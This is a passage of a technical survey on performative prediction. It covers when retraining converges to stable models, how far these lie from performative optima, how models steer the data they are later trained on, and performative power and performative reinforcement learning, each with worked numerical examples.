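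Perdomo and colleagues could guarantee convergence of this method only for $\varepsilon$ below $m/(L+m)$, even with tiny steps, and left open whether it also converges for $\varepsilon$ between that bound and $m/L$. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that a suitable constant step size works for every $\varepsilon$ below $m/L$, provided the stable model is not on the edge of the allowed set. They also proved that for $\varepsilon$ at or above $m/L$, there are problems on which every choice of step sizes fails.

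Small steps don't always help. If the outcome is $1+1.5\theta$, it exceeds $\theta$ whenever $\theta>-2$, so every step, however short, raises $\theta$ further. But small steps do help if the response is self-negating. Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes when the forecast is 30, and each minute the forecast falls below 30 adds 1.5 minutes to the trip, while each minute above 30 subtracts 1.5. Full retraining moves the forecast from 20 to 45 to 7.5, with ever wider swings. A developer who moves the forecast only a fifth of the way towards the observed time gets 20, 25, 27.5 and 28.75, and the forecast converges to 30. Whether small steps help therefore depends on the direction of the response, while $\varepsilon$ measures only its size.

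Real developers also see only a sample of the induced data, so each refit misses the exact best fit. If each miss is bounded, the errors need not accumulate. *The Reflexivity Threshold* (2026) proves, for several institutions that retrain at once, that the models end up within $\bar\eta/(1-\alpha)$ of equilibrium, where $\bar\eta$ bounds the error per round and $\alpha$ is the contraction factor. Near the threshold, retraining can greatly amplify sampling noise. An error of 0.01 per round leaves a final error of at most 0.0125 if $\alpha$ is 0.2, but up to 0.1 if $\alpha$ is 0.9.

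How much data keeps the error small? Perdomo and colleagues required that each sample be close to the true distribution in Wasserstein distance. To end within a distance $r$ of the stable model, their theorem needs $\varepsilon<m/(2L)$ and a sample in each round that grows like

$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon r}\right)^{k},$$

where $k$ is the number of coordinates in a data point. With $\varepsilon r=0.1$, this is a thousand for three coordinates and a hundred billion for the eleven in the credit data (ten features and the outcome), before constants and a logarithmic factor. The bound even rises as $\varepsilon$ falls, though a weaker response should make the problem easier. This suggests that the number owes more to the method of proof than to the problem.

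### Deploying every update or waiting

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues avoided this explosion by analysing stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model after each data point. A developer can then release the model after every update (greedy deployment) or make many updates on data from one deployed model before releasing the next (lazy deployment). Under lazy deployment, the number of updates between releases grows over time, for example in proportion to $k^\alpha$ for the $k$th release.

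Greedy and lazy deployment both converge when $\varepsilon<m/L$. Under greedy deployment, the expected squared distance to the stable model falls in proportion to $1/k$, as in ordinary learning, but with $m-\varepsilon L$ replacing $m$ in the rate. Greedy deployment is therefore very slow when $\varepsilon$ is close to $m/L$. Lazy deployment approximates full retraining and needs fewer releases but more data. Ignoring constants, reaching a squared distance of 0.0001 takes on the order of 10,000 data points and as many releases with greedy deployment, and about 100 releases and a million data points with lazy deployment at $\alpha=2$.

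Experiments agree with this. In one, the model estimates the mean of a normal distribution, and deploying the estimate $\theta$ moves the true mean to $10+\varepsilon\theta$, so the stable estimate is $10/(1-\varepsilon)$. Greedy deployment did better when the response was weak, and lazy deployment when it was strong. The credit simulator showed the same pattern, with greedy ahead at $\varepsilon=0.001$ and lazy far ahead at $\varepsilon=100$. Short intervals between deployments gave faster progress early on, but long ones did better later.

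In practice, model releases are often scarcer than data. Kehrenberg and colleagues consider repeated risk minimization feasible only when samples are easy to obtain, as in a simulation, because it may take many rounds and each round needs many samples.

### Neural networks

These results do not cover neural networks, including those used as reward models, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. Measuring the response per unit of parameter change is also odd, because a loan applicant reacts to the prediction, and two networks with very different parameters can make identical predictions.

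Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, therefore measure how sensitive the data distribution is to the model's predictions. They treat the distribution as depending on the prediction function $f$ and assume that a small average change in predictions changes the distribution only a little. The loss has to be strongly convex in the prediction, not in the parameters, and squared error meets this condition for any network.

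In exchange, they make stronger assumptions about the data. They replace the Wasserstein distance with the χ² divergence,

$$\chi^2(D',D)=\int\frac{(p'(z)-p(z))^2}{p(z)}\,dz,$$

which compares the two densities point by point and is infinite if $D'$ contains cases that $D$ rules out. The distribution map must satisfy $\chi^2(D(f'),D(f))\le\varepsilon\|f-f'\|^2$, with the difference in predictions averaged over the original population. This excludes the credit simulation above, in which applicants move to entirely new feature values. It is also enough, for their second condition, that no kind of applicant becomes more than $C$ times rarer after deployment. Finally, the slope of the loss in the prediction must never exceed some number $M$. Retraining then contracts the distance between prediction functions by the factor

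$$\frac{\sqrt{C\varepsilon}\,M}{m}.$$

If this factor is below 1, and the average of any two available prediction functions is also available, retraining converges to a unique stable classifier. Networks of a fixed size usually fail the averaging requirement. For them, the paper proves only that, with squared error, retraining gets close to the stable classifier if twice the factor is below 1. The remaining distance shrinks as the networks better approximate the functions they should learn. Both results assume that each round finds the best network for the data, which ordinary training does not guarantee.

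The Wasserstein distance would not work in this setting. Mofakhami and colleagues give an example in which the prediction is $(s/\varepsilon)x$, the loss is lowest when the prediction equals 3.75, and deploying the model with parameter $s$ moves the whole population to $x=\varepsilon s$. The next parameter $s'$ must then satisfy $s\,s'=3.75$, so retraining that starts at 1.5 alternates forever between 1.5 and 2.5. When $\varepsilon$ is small, people hardly move, but the predictions are so steep that even a tiny move matters.

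The experiment used a response designed to meet the conditions. The bank rejects each applicant with a probability equal to the forecast plus a constant $\delta$, and a rejected applicant swaps their strategic features for those of a randomly chosen person. The factor is then $(1-\delta)/\delta$, and the guarantee for neural networks requires $\delta$ above about 0.67. A small two-layer network did converge on credit data at $\delta=0.7$ and $0.9$. But $\delta$ is also the lowest possible rejection rate, so the guarantee covers only a bank that rejects at least two thirds of applicants whatever its model predicts. Retraining is safe at such a bank because the model has little influence.

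Another approach for non-convex losses is to accept a weaker guarantee. Kehrenberg and colleagues report a result by Li and Wai in which stochastic updates reach a model whose average gradient on the data it induces is close to zero. Small changes to such a model barely improve its fit to that data, but a very different model might still fit it better.

### Populations with a memory

The results so far assume that the data settle fully after each deployment and keep no trace of earlier models. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop this assumption by letting the next distribution, $\mathrm{Tr}(\theta,Q)$, depend on both the deployed model $\theta$ and the previous distribution $Q$. A stable point is then a pair $(\theta,Q)$ such that deploying $\theta$ leaves $Q$ unchanged and $\theta$ is the best model for $Q$.

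Their convergence theorem bounds the influence of both inputs:

$$W\big(\mathrm{Tr}(\theta,Q),\mathrm{Tr}(\theta',Q')\big)\le\varepsilon\,W(Q,Q')+\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|.$$

The earlier proof carries over with one change. If two distributions are $W$ apart, the models fitted to them are at most $(L/m)W$ apart. Both differences affect the next distributions, which are therefore at most $\varepsilon(1+L/m)W$ apart. Retraining converges to a unique stable pair if $\varepsilon(1+L/m)<1$, that is, if $\varepsilon<m/(L+m)$.

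Memory often only slows convergence. Suppose that in each period only 20% of the bank's borrowers respond to the current forecast, while the rest default at the previous period's rate. A bank that retrains every period then raises its forecast from 10% to 10.6%, then to 11.1%, and eventually approaches the same 14.3% as before. Each period multiplies the remaining gap by 0.86, instead of 0.3 without memory. Retraining converges here even though the previous distribution's weight of 0.8 exceeds the limit of 0.5 in the condition above.

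The bank could also keep each model for ten periods, so that most borrowers have responded before it retrains. Each refit would then leave about 38% of the gap. Retraining every period would leave only 22% after ten periods, but would require ten deployments.

In *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation*, Li and Wai (2021) study individuals whose past data affects how they respond to the model. Each new data point depends on the previous one and on the current model, as when a borrower adjusts their finances a little at a time. If the model stayed fixed, the data would eventually follow $D(\theta)$, but the developer updates the model after every observation and so always learns from people who are still adjusting.

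### Beyond the threshold

When the response is stronger than $m/L$, no known algorithm, retraining or otherwise, is guaranteed to find a stable model efficiently. Anagnostides and colleagues proved that the problem is then PPAD-complete, which makes it as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium in a general game. If the response can jump, as at the school, a stable model may not exist.

Farina and Perdomo avoid both obstacles with their randomized mixtures of models. Their argument uses regret, which is the total loss of the deployed models, each measured on the data from its own deployment, minus the total loss of the best single model on the same data. Many standard learning methods, including gradient descent, keep the average regret close to zero for any sequence of data, even one that reacts to the models. A random draw from the deployed models is then approximately stable, as in the school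 example. This also holds when the data depend on the entire history of deployments. The table summarizes current knowledge, where $T$ is the number of deployments and the rates omit constants and logarithmic factors.

| Loss and response | Single stable model | Distance of the mixture from stability |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth, strongly convex loss; ρ below 1 | Exists, and retraining finds it | 1/T |
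| Smooth, strongly convex loss; ρ clearly above 1 | PPAD-complete to find | 1/T |
| Squared or log loss; any response | May not exist | 1/T |
| Any convex loss; any response | May not exist | 1/√T |

A stable mixture is a weaker result than a stable model because the institution has to keep drawing at random from its old models, and any one of them may poorly fit the data that results from deploying it.

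The number of deployments can also be large. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, give the example of a social media platform that collects hundreds of thousands of data points a day but can release a new model only a few dozen times a year. Their algorithm finds a mixture with error $a$ in roughly $d\log(1/a)$ deployments, where $d$ is the number of parameters. For eleven parameters and an error of 0.001, this is about 76 deployments, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

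If $\rho$ is at most 1, the developer can then average the parameters of the models in the mixture to get a single stable model. This works even at $\rho=1$, where ordinary retraining is not guaranteed to converge. The example with outcome $1+\theta$ has no stable model because $\theta$ is unbounded there, whereas the algorithm assumes a bounded set of parameters. If $\theta$ can be at most 10, then $\theta=10$ is stable, because the outcome is 11 and no allowed value of $\theta$ is closer to it.

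For a network with millions of parameters, $d\log(1/a)$ deployments are not feasible. Farina and Perdomo also prove that no method can do much better against the worst possible response when the error must be smaller than $1/d$.

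## Can a learner find the performative optimum, and what does the optimum reward?

All of the methods above aim for a stable model. Whether a developer should settle for one depends on how far it can lie from the optimum, and Perdomo and colleagues prove a bound on that distance. Suppose the loss is $m$-strongly convex and changes by at most $K$ per unit of change in the data point. If the distribution map is ε-sensitive, every stable model and every optimal one satisfy

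$$\|\theta_{PO}-\theta_{PS}\|\le\frac{2K\varepsilon}{m}.$$

To prove the bound, let $r$ be the distance between the two models. On the data from the stable model, strong convexity makes the optimal model's loss higher than the stable model's by at least $mr^2/2$. Deploying the optimal model instead moves the data by at most $\varepsilon r$, which can lower its loss by at most $K\varepsilon r$. The optimal model's performative risk is no higher than the stable model's, so this reduction must be at least as large as the original gap. Therefore $mr^2/2\le K\varepsilon r$, which gives $r\le 2K\varepsilon/m$.

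For the bank, $K=1$, $m=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.3$, so the optimum lies within 30 percentage points of the stable forecast of 14.3%. This rules out every forecast above 44.3%, and the optimum is actually 0%. The bound on the loss is much weaker. Perdomo and colleagues show that if retraining converges, the stable model's performative risk exceeds the optimum's by at most $2K\varepsilon(K'+K\varepsilon)/m$, where $K'$ limits how fast the loss changes with the parameters. For the bank, $K'=2$ and the bound is 0.69. The actual difference is about 0.022, and even forecasting 50% for everybody would give a loss of only 0.25.

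### A stable model that is the worst available

*Outside the Echo Chamber* contains an example in which the stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. In a version with invented numbers, a video platform promotes a genre with intensity $\theta$ between 0 and 1, and viewers' interest in the genre settles at $z=0.7\,\theta$. The platform earns $\theta z$ and pays $\theta^2/2$ for the promotion, so its loss is $\theta^2/2-\theta z$.

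At full promotion, interest is 0.7 and the profit is 0.2. An analyst who takes this interest as given will recommend cutting promotion to 0.7, for an expected profit of 0.245. But the cut lowers interest to 0.49, and the actual profit is 0.098. The next refit cuts promotion to 0.49, and further refits drive promotion, interest and profit toward zero. Zero promotion is the only stable model, and every other level of promotion earns more profit.

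The distance bound doesn't help here, because with $K=1$ and $m=1$ it equals 1.4, and no two models are more than 1 apart. Letting the platform promote more heavily would make the bound even less useful, because $K$ grows with the largest allowed $\theta$.

Retraining converges in this example because $\varepsilon=0.7$ is below the threshold $m/L=1$. In the general version, retraining leads to the worst model whenever $\varepsilon$ is between $m/(2L)$ and $m/L$.

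### Concave risk and mixture dominance

The platform's performative risk, $-0.2\,\theta^2$, is concave (it curves downwards), even though the loss is convex (it curves upwards) for any fixed level of interest. The difference comes from the product $\theta z$, which is linear in $\theta$ when $z$ is fixed but becomes $0.7\,\theta^2$ when $z$ follows $\theta$, outweighing the $\theta^2/2$ term. Concavity makes the optimum harder to find because a downhill path can end at the wrong edge of the allowed set, whereas on a convex function every downhill path leads towards the lowest value.

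Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, who wrote *Outside the Echo Chamber*, therefore looked for conditions that make the performative risk convex. Their main one is mixture dominance. For any two models $\theta$ and $\theta'$, any weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and any fixed model $\theta_0$ that we score on the data, it requires

$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta')}\,\ell(z;\theta_0)\ \le\ \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta_0)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta')}\,\ell(z;\theta_0).$$

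In words, deploying a model halfway between two others must not produce data that are harder to predict than an equal mixture of the data from those two. The school with the cutoff at 1/2 violates this condition. Everyone graduates if it deploys 0.4 and nobody does if it deploys 0.6, so a forecast of 1 has a loss of 0.5 on the mixture. If it deploys 0.5, nobody graduates, and the same forecast has a loss of 1.

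Mixture dominance holds when the probability of an outcome is linear in the parameters, as in the bank example. It also holds when deployment shifts or stretches the data linearly and the loss is convex in the data.

Under this condition, the curvature of the performative risk is at least $m-2\varepsilon L$. The risk is convex if $\varepsilon\le m/(2L)$, which is half the threshold for retraining to converge. For the bank, the formula gives $2-1.2=0.8$, the exact curvature of its performative risk. If each point of forecast risk added 0.6 points of actual risk instead of 0.3, retraining would still converge, to 25%, but the performative risk would be concave.

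For some combinations of loss and response, the performative risk is convex no matter how strongly the model affects the data. Suppose a forecast of the winning margin in an election keeps some voters at home, so that the actual margin shifts linearly with the model's parameters. The forecast error is then also linear in the parameters, so its square is convex.

The stable and optimal models can still differ when the risk is convex. Suppose an outcome always averages 10 but has a standard deviation equal to the forecast. The stable forecast is 10, with an expected squared error of 100. The optimal forecast is 5, which is 5 below the average outcome but halves the standard deviation, so the expected squared error falls to 50.

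### Estimating the response

Even a convex performative risk is hard to minimize, because part of its slope comes from how the data change when the model changes. The learner can't calculate that part from data collected under the current model, and retraining leaves it out.

The simplest remedy is derivative-free search, which deploys slightly altered models, measures their losses, and adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. This requires no description of $D(\theta)$, but getting within $a$ of the lowest risk takes on the order of $d^2/a^2$ samples for a model with $d$ parameters, even when the risk is convex.

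Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic propose a two-stage method that needs fewer samples. They assume that deployment shifts each data point linearly, $z=z_0+A\theta$, where $z_0$ is the data point without the model's influence and $A$ is an unknown matrix.

1. In the first stage, the learner deploys many random models, records one data point from each, and estimates $A$ by regressing the data on the parameters. It then deploys $\theta=0$ repeatedly to collect values of $z_0$.
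2. In the second stage, it simulates the data for any $\theta$ by adding the estimated shift to those values, and minimizes the average loss on the simulated data. This stage requires no deployments.

The number of samples is now on the order of $d/a$ if data points have about as many coordinates as the model has parameters. With ten parameters and $a=0.01$, that is a thousand samples instead of a million, ignoring constants.

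On the credit-scoring simulator, a few thousand samples were enough for the two-stage method, while derivative-free search had not fully converged after a million. At $\varepsilon=0.0001$, both methods reached clearly higher accuracy than greedy and lazy retraining. At $\varepsilon=100$, the two-stage method lost only a little accuracy, retraining stopped improving after about 10,000 samples, and the researchers could not get derivative-free search to work. But the simulated applicants were programmed to shift their features linearly, which guaranteed that the two-stage method's central assumption held. A real bank would also have trouble justifying thousands of loans priced by random models.

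Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a result by Lin and Zrnic that bounds the excess risk when the assumed response is wrong. The excess risk is at most a fixed misspecification error plus a statistical error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ for $n$ samples. More data can't remove the fixed part, but when data are few, a roughly correct model of the response can still beat a method that assumes nothing about the response.

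If forecasts affect only outcomes, a bank may be able to learn the response from its old records, without experiments. It treats the past forecast as one more input when predicting defaults, an approach that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace to Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang. But the old forecasts were calculated from the applicants' features. If applicants with the same features always received the same forecast, the bank may be unable to separate the effect of the forecast from that of the features. Adding some randomness to the forecasts solves this, provided the bank also stores each forecast.

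Fybish and Susnjak describe another method, which estimates the costs and benefits people weigh when they react and derives the distribution map from these. Cyffers, Atif and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift*, assume that the learner knows how deployment transforms the data but not how the data are distributed. If everyone's features shift by the same known function of $\theta$, the missing part of the slope is the average slope of the loss with respect to the features, multiplied by the rate at which the shift changes with $\theta$. An earlier estimator needed a formula for the whole data distribution, and its variance grew with the square of the dimension in a Gaussian example. Cyffers and colleagues also prove convexity for a class of problems without limiting the strength of the effect, provided that a more accurate classifier makes the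 task harder, as when rejected applicants imitate accepted ones.

### Searching by deployment

If the performative risk isn't convex and nobody knows the form of the response, the learner has to explore. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, adapt methods from the bandit problem, in which a gambler looks for the best of many slot machines and pays for every try. A developer who deploys a model learns more than a gambler does, because the deployment yields a dataset on which the developer can score every other model. Only the effect of the shift in the data remains uncertain, and for a model $\theta'$ that nobody has deployed, sensitivity limits it:

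$$\big|PR(\theta')-\mathrm{DPR}(\theta_t,\theta')\big|\le K\varepsilon\,\|\theta'-\theta_t\|.$$

Suppose the bank has deployed the stable forecast of 14.3%, at a loss of 0.122. On the resulting records, a forecast of 60% has a loss of 0.331. Deploying that forecast would change the data, but this could lower the loss by at most 0.137, to 0.194, which is still above 0.122. The bank can therefore discard it without charging anyone the matching interest rate. A forecast of 0% has a loss of 0.143 on the same records, which is also higher than the current loss, but its performative risk could be as low as 0.100, so the bank should try it.

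The method needs an upper limit on $\varepsilon$ but doesn't need convexity or a formula for the response. It can need many deployments, however, because the average excess risk over $T$ deployments falls roughly like $T^{-1/(d+2)}$, where $d$ can be as large as the number of parameters. With $d=10$, halving the excess takes about 4,000 times as many deployments.

| Method | What the learner must know about D(θ) | Main drawback |
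|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Nothing, though convergence needs a small ε | Finds a stable model, which may be far from optimal |
| Derivative-free search | That the performative risk is convex | Many samples and deployments |
| Two-stage method | The form of the response, such as a linear shift | A wrong form leaves a permanent error |
| Gradient with a known shift | How the shift depends on θ | Somebody must first find this out |
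| Bandit search | An upper limit on ε | Very many deployments unless the model is small |

### Learning and steering

A learner that does find the optimum may have improved its predictions in either of two ways. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them by comparing a new model $\theta$ with the model $\phi$ that produced the current data:

$$PR(\theta)=\underbrace{\mathrm{DPR}(\phi,\theta)}_{\text{learning}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{DPR}(\theta,\theta)-\mathrm{DPR}(\phi,\theta)}_{\text{steering}}.$$

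A model can lower its loss by learning, which means fitting the existing pattern better, or by steering, which means moving the population towards data on which its loss is lower. When the bank lowers its forecast from 14.3% to 0%, its loss on the existing records rises from 0.122 to 0.143. The fall in defaults then lowers the loss by 0.043, to 0.100, so the whole improvement is due to steering.

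Borrowers benefit in this case, but minimizing the loss doesn't guarantee that. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) suggests that a video platform could reward creators for consistency, which makes their audiences more predictable, or recommend addictive videos. Strategic classification has a similar problem. The optimal rule for the school that counts books is to require fourteen, which forces families who already own ten to buy four more just so the school can tell them apart from others. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that, among a broad class of assumptions about how applicants behave, the standard assumption of perfect rationality leads to the optimal rules that burden applicants most.

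A developer can add a penalty for unwanted data to the loss, for example a term that increases with each default. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic point out that this penalty has no effect on retraining. Each refit compares models on the same records, so the number of defaults, and therefore the penalty, is the same for every model. The penalty only affects a learner that accounts for its own influence on the data.

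Tsoy, Kirev and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables*, calculate how the optimum affects forecasts and outcomes in a simple case. As with the coin, the expected squared error is the squared gap between the forecast and the actual rate plus the variance of the outcome, so pushing the rate away from 50% can lower the error. In one of their scenarios, a company forecasts how often its drug works, and a placebo effect makes the outcome follow the forecast. Suppose the cure rate would be 60% without any influence, and the actual rate is 0.3 times the forecast plus 0.7 times 60%. An ordinary forecast of 60% matches the actual rate. The optimal forecast is 67.5%, which raises the actual rate to 62.25%. More patients recover, but the company overstates the cure rate by 5.25 points and lowers its expected squared error by less than 1%.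 If each one-point increase in the forecast raises the actual rate by half a point or more, the optimal forecast is always 0% or 100%.

Suppose instead that forecasts are self-negating. The chance that road A is the less busy of two roads is 60% without forecasts and $72\%-0.3q$ after a forecast of $q$. A forecaster who announces 60% is wrong by six points, because the chance then falls to 54%. The optimal forecast is 54.4%, which makes the actual chance 55.7% and leaves an error of 1.3 points. Repeated retraining would eventually remove this error by settling at about 55.4%, but a forecaster who stays at the optimum will always be off by 1.3 points. When drivers respond strongly and forecasts change faster than drivers can adapt, the optimal forecasts can send traffic back and forth between the roads.

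The analysis covers a single rate with a linear response, and the researchers tested it only in simulations. They expect the preference for less uncertain outcomes to appear in other problems, because the squared error splits into the same two terms for many kinds of data.

### Performative power

How much a firm can gain by steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and colleagues define its performative power as

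$$P=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\ \frac1{|\mathcal U|}\sum_{u\in\mathcal U}\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{dist}\big(z(u),z_f(u)\big).$$

Here $\mathcal U$ is the set of people, $\mathcal F$ is the set of actions open to the firm, $z(u)$ is person $u$'s current data, and $z_f(u)$ is what their data would be if the firm took action $f$. Power is the largest average change in people's data the firm could cause. If the bank now forecasts 14.3%, forecasting 100% would have the largest effect, raising the default rate from 14.3% to 40%. If we measure only defaults, the bank's power is about 0.26.

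A firm that fits the best model to its current data has a performative risk at most $4KP$ above the optimum. This bound is informative when power is small. With $K=1$ and $P=0.001$, for example, the firm can gain at most 0.004 by anticipating its own influence. For the bank, the bound is about 1.03, more than the largest possible squared error. High power therefore makes large gains from steering possible but doesn't show that they exist.

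Competition reduces a firm's power. In strategic classification, how much people will change their features depends on how much better acceptance is than their next best option. At the school that counts books, a place is worth 2 and each book costs 0.4. Five books would cost as much as the place is worth, so families buy at most four. If another school offered a place worth 1, they would buy at most two. In a simple model with two firms that offer perfect substitutes, each firm's power falls to zero in equilibrium, much as two sellers of identical goods drive prices down to cost. Personalization increases power, because the firm can then get each person to change as much as that person is willing to.

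Market structure can determine whether firms end up near a performatively stable point or at a performative optimum. Hardt and colleagues consider a market in which many firms share a loss function, divide the users equally, and each anticipate their own effect. As the number of firms grows, each firm's influence shrinks toward zero, and a symmetric equilibrium approaches a performatively stable point of the whole market. If the firms colluded, they would choose the same performative optimum as a monopolist.

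An investigator doesn't need to know a firm's goals to measure its power, because the effect of any single action gives a lower bound. Suppose a platform swaps the top two recommendations for all viewers, and the share who watch the video originally ranked first drops by 10 percentage points. The platform's power over what people watch is then at least 0.1. Hardt and colleagues propose reusing existing studies of display position in this way, assuming that what one viewer sees does not affect what another watches.

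### Changing the data and learning from them

A strong influence also makes it harder to learn from a sample. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) ask how well a model trained on some people will work for a whole population when either group may react to it. In one example, a job centre forecasts who will stay unemployed and sends those at highest risk on training courses. If the courses work, the centre's later records show fewer long-term unemployed people than they would have without the courses, and a model retrained on these records may mislead job centres elsewhere.

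The resulting error has proven upper limits. One part of the limit shrinks as the sample grows. Another part depends on the share of people in the sample whose data changed in response to the forecasts, and a larger sample reduces it only if that share also falls. This second part grows with each round of retraining, and it grows exponentially if $\varepsilon(1+L/m)$ is above 1. This is the same quantity that had to stay below 1 for retraining to converge in a population with memory.

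The researchers illustrate the limits with German labour-market records. Of 60,147 people who had lost their jobs in 2012, 1,816 had a change in at least one recorded feature after 14 days. With 95% confidence, the retrained model's error on the original population exceeds its training error by at most 0.30 in logarithmic loss. For comparison, a forecast of 50% for everybody scores 0.69. Sampling error accounts for about 0.01 of the limit, and the 3% of people whose data changed account for 0.29. The researchers also simulated giving training courses to between 1% and 50% of job seekers, and the limit rose with the share who received one.

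These figures illustrate how the limits behave and do not measure a real system's errors. Applying the theory properly would require records of the forecasts people received, which are rarely available. The limits also allow for an unlikely worst case. If a navigation app were tested in San Francisco and then released to the whole Bay Area, the worst case would be that the test drivers behave exactly as forecast while everyone else does the opposite.

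Rodemann and colleagues recommend deploying the model fitted to the original sample because it has the tightest guarantee, though a retrained model could still be more accurate. They would use the later records to estimate how many people will react, which tightens the guarantee further. In the first stage of the two-stage method, the learner also deploys models to find out how people respond.

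## What changes when the deployed model is a policy that acts over time?

A bank's forecast leads to one decision about a loan. A recommender system or a self-driving car makes a long series of decisions, and each one affects the situation it faces next. Reinforcement learning treats such problems as Markov decision processes. At each step, the system is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r(s,a)$ and moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The value of a policy is its expected total reward, where a reward $k$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^k$ and $\gamma$ is called the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has a total value of $1/(1-0.9)=10$.

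A policy in an ordinary decision process already influences which states it meets, but the functions $r$ and $P$ stay fixed. Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, let both depend on the deployed policy. Once self-driving cars are common, for example, pedestrians and other drivers may behave differently, so the same manoeuvre in the same traffic can have a different result. Write $r_\pi$ and $P_\pi$ for the rewards and transitions that result from deploying $\pi$. The value function then has two indices:

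$$V^{\pi}_{\pi'}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge0}\gamma^k\,r_{\pi'}(s_k,a_k)\Big],$$

where the actions come from $\pi$, and the rewards and transitions from the environment that $\pi'$ induces. This is the counterpart of the decoupled performative risk, except that higher is better. The two notions of a best policy are

$$\pi_S\in\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\pi_S}\quad\text{(stable)},\qquad \pi_O\in\arg\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_{\pi}\quad\text{(optimal)}.$$

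Mandal and colleagues show with a single state and two actions that the two can differ. To give their example some invented details, suppose a radio station plays new songs a fraction $\theta$ of the time and old hits otherwise. A few new songs keep listeners from tiring of the hits, but listeners like each new song less if there are many. A new song earns $0.5-0.2\,\theta$ and a hit earns $0.5+0.2\,\theta$, so the average reward per song is

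$$0.5+0.2\,\theta(1-2\theta).$$

If the station plays only hits, both kinds of song would earn 0.5 a step, so retraining finds no better policy and this one is stable. The optimal policy plays new songs a quarter of the time and earns 0.525. But under that policy, hits earn 0.55 and new songs 0.45, so retraining on its data drops the new songs and the average falls back to 0.5. Retraining also drops the new songs from any other starting point, because hits earn more whenever $\theta$ is above zero.

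### Why the earlier proof fails

The contraction proof for predictors compares the best models for two different datasets, and both models are available whichever dataset the developer has. To adapt the proof, Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by its occupancy measure $d(s,a)$, the expected discounted number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value is then simply $\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\,r(s,a)$. But not every $d$ is possible. Visits to a state have to equal the chance $\rho(s)$ of starting there plus the discounted arrivals after each action $b$ in each state $x$:

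$$\sum_a d(s,a)=\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{x,b}P(s\mid x,b)\,d(x,b)\quad\text{for every }s.$$

This set of possible occupancy measures changes when the transitions change. Suppose a tutoring program's student starts as a beginner, and each lesson makes the student advanced with probability 0.5. With $\gamma=0.9$, about 1.8 of the 10 discounted lessons go to a beginner and 8.2 to an advanced student. If students come to rely on the program's hints and the probability falls to 0.1, the split becomes 5.3 and 4.7, and no policy can restore the old split. The earlier proof relies on the fact that moving from one best model towards the other can't improve the fit to the first model's data. Here that move may lead to an occupancy measure that is impossible in the environment, in which case the fact no longer holds.

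There is a second problem. The value is linear in $d$, so retraining can jump between extremes, as it did with the linear loss for predictors. Mandal and colleagues therefore subtract a quadratic penalty. After observing the rewards $r_t$ and transitions $P_t$, the learner maximizes

$$\sum_{s,a}\Big[r_t(s,a)\,d(s,a)-\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,d(s,a)^2\Big]$$

over the occupancy measures possible under $P_t$, and deploys the corresponding policy. The weight $\lambda$ now supplies the curvature.

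To deal with the moving set, they turn to the dual problem, which replaces each constraint with a price $h(s)$ for violating it. The prices can be any real numbers, so the set of candidates no longer changes. The transitions now appear in the objective instead, where the earlier kind of argument can handle them:

1. The dual objective is strongly convex, with constant $A(1-\gamma)^2/\lambda$ for $A$ actions.
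2. Its slope could respond very strongly to the transitions if the prices were huge. But the best prices have a norm of at most $3S/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $S$ is the number of states, so a small change in the environment moves them only a little.
3. The quadratic penalty gives a formula for turning prices back into occupancies, $d(s,a)=\frac1\lambda\big(r(s,a)-h(s)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')\big)$ wherever this is not negative. A small change in the prices therefore means a small change in the policy's behaviour.

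### How large the penalty has to be

The theorem assumes that a change in the occupancy measure changes the rewards by at most $\varepsilon_r$ times as much, and the transitions by at most $\varepsilon_p$ times as much. This alone ensures that a stable solution exists. Retraining converges to it if

$$\lambda>\frac{12\,S^{3/2}\,(2\varepsilon_r+5S\varepsilon_p)}{(1-\gamma)^4}.$$

With 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9, a reward sensitivity of 0.01 and fixed transitions, the right-hand side is about 76,000.

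A penalty this large overwhelms the original objective. Suppose each state has four actions and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The total reward can't exceed 10, but the penalty is at least 95,000, even for a policy that spreads its visits evenly over the 40 combinations of state and action. Maximizing the penalized objective means finding the achievable occupancy measure closest to $r/\lambda$. Since $r/\lambda$ is almost zero, the result is almost the same as ignoring the rewards and spreading visits as evenly as the transitions allow. Taking the rewards into account adds at most $40/76{,}000$, or about 0.0005, to the total reward. Retraining stabilizes under these conditions because the rewards barely affect which policy is chosen.

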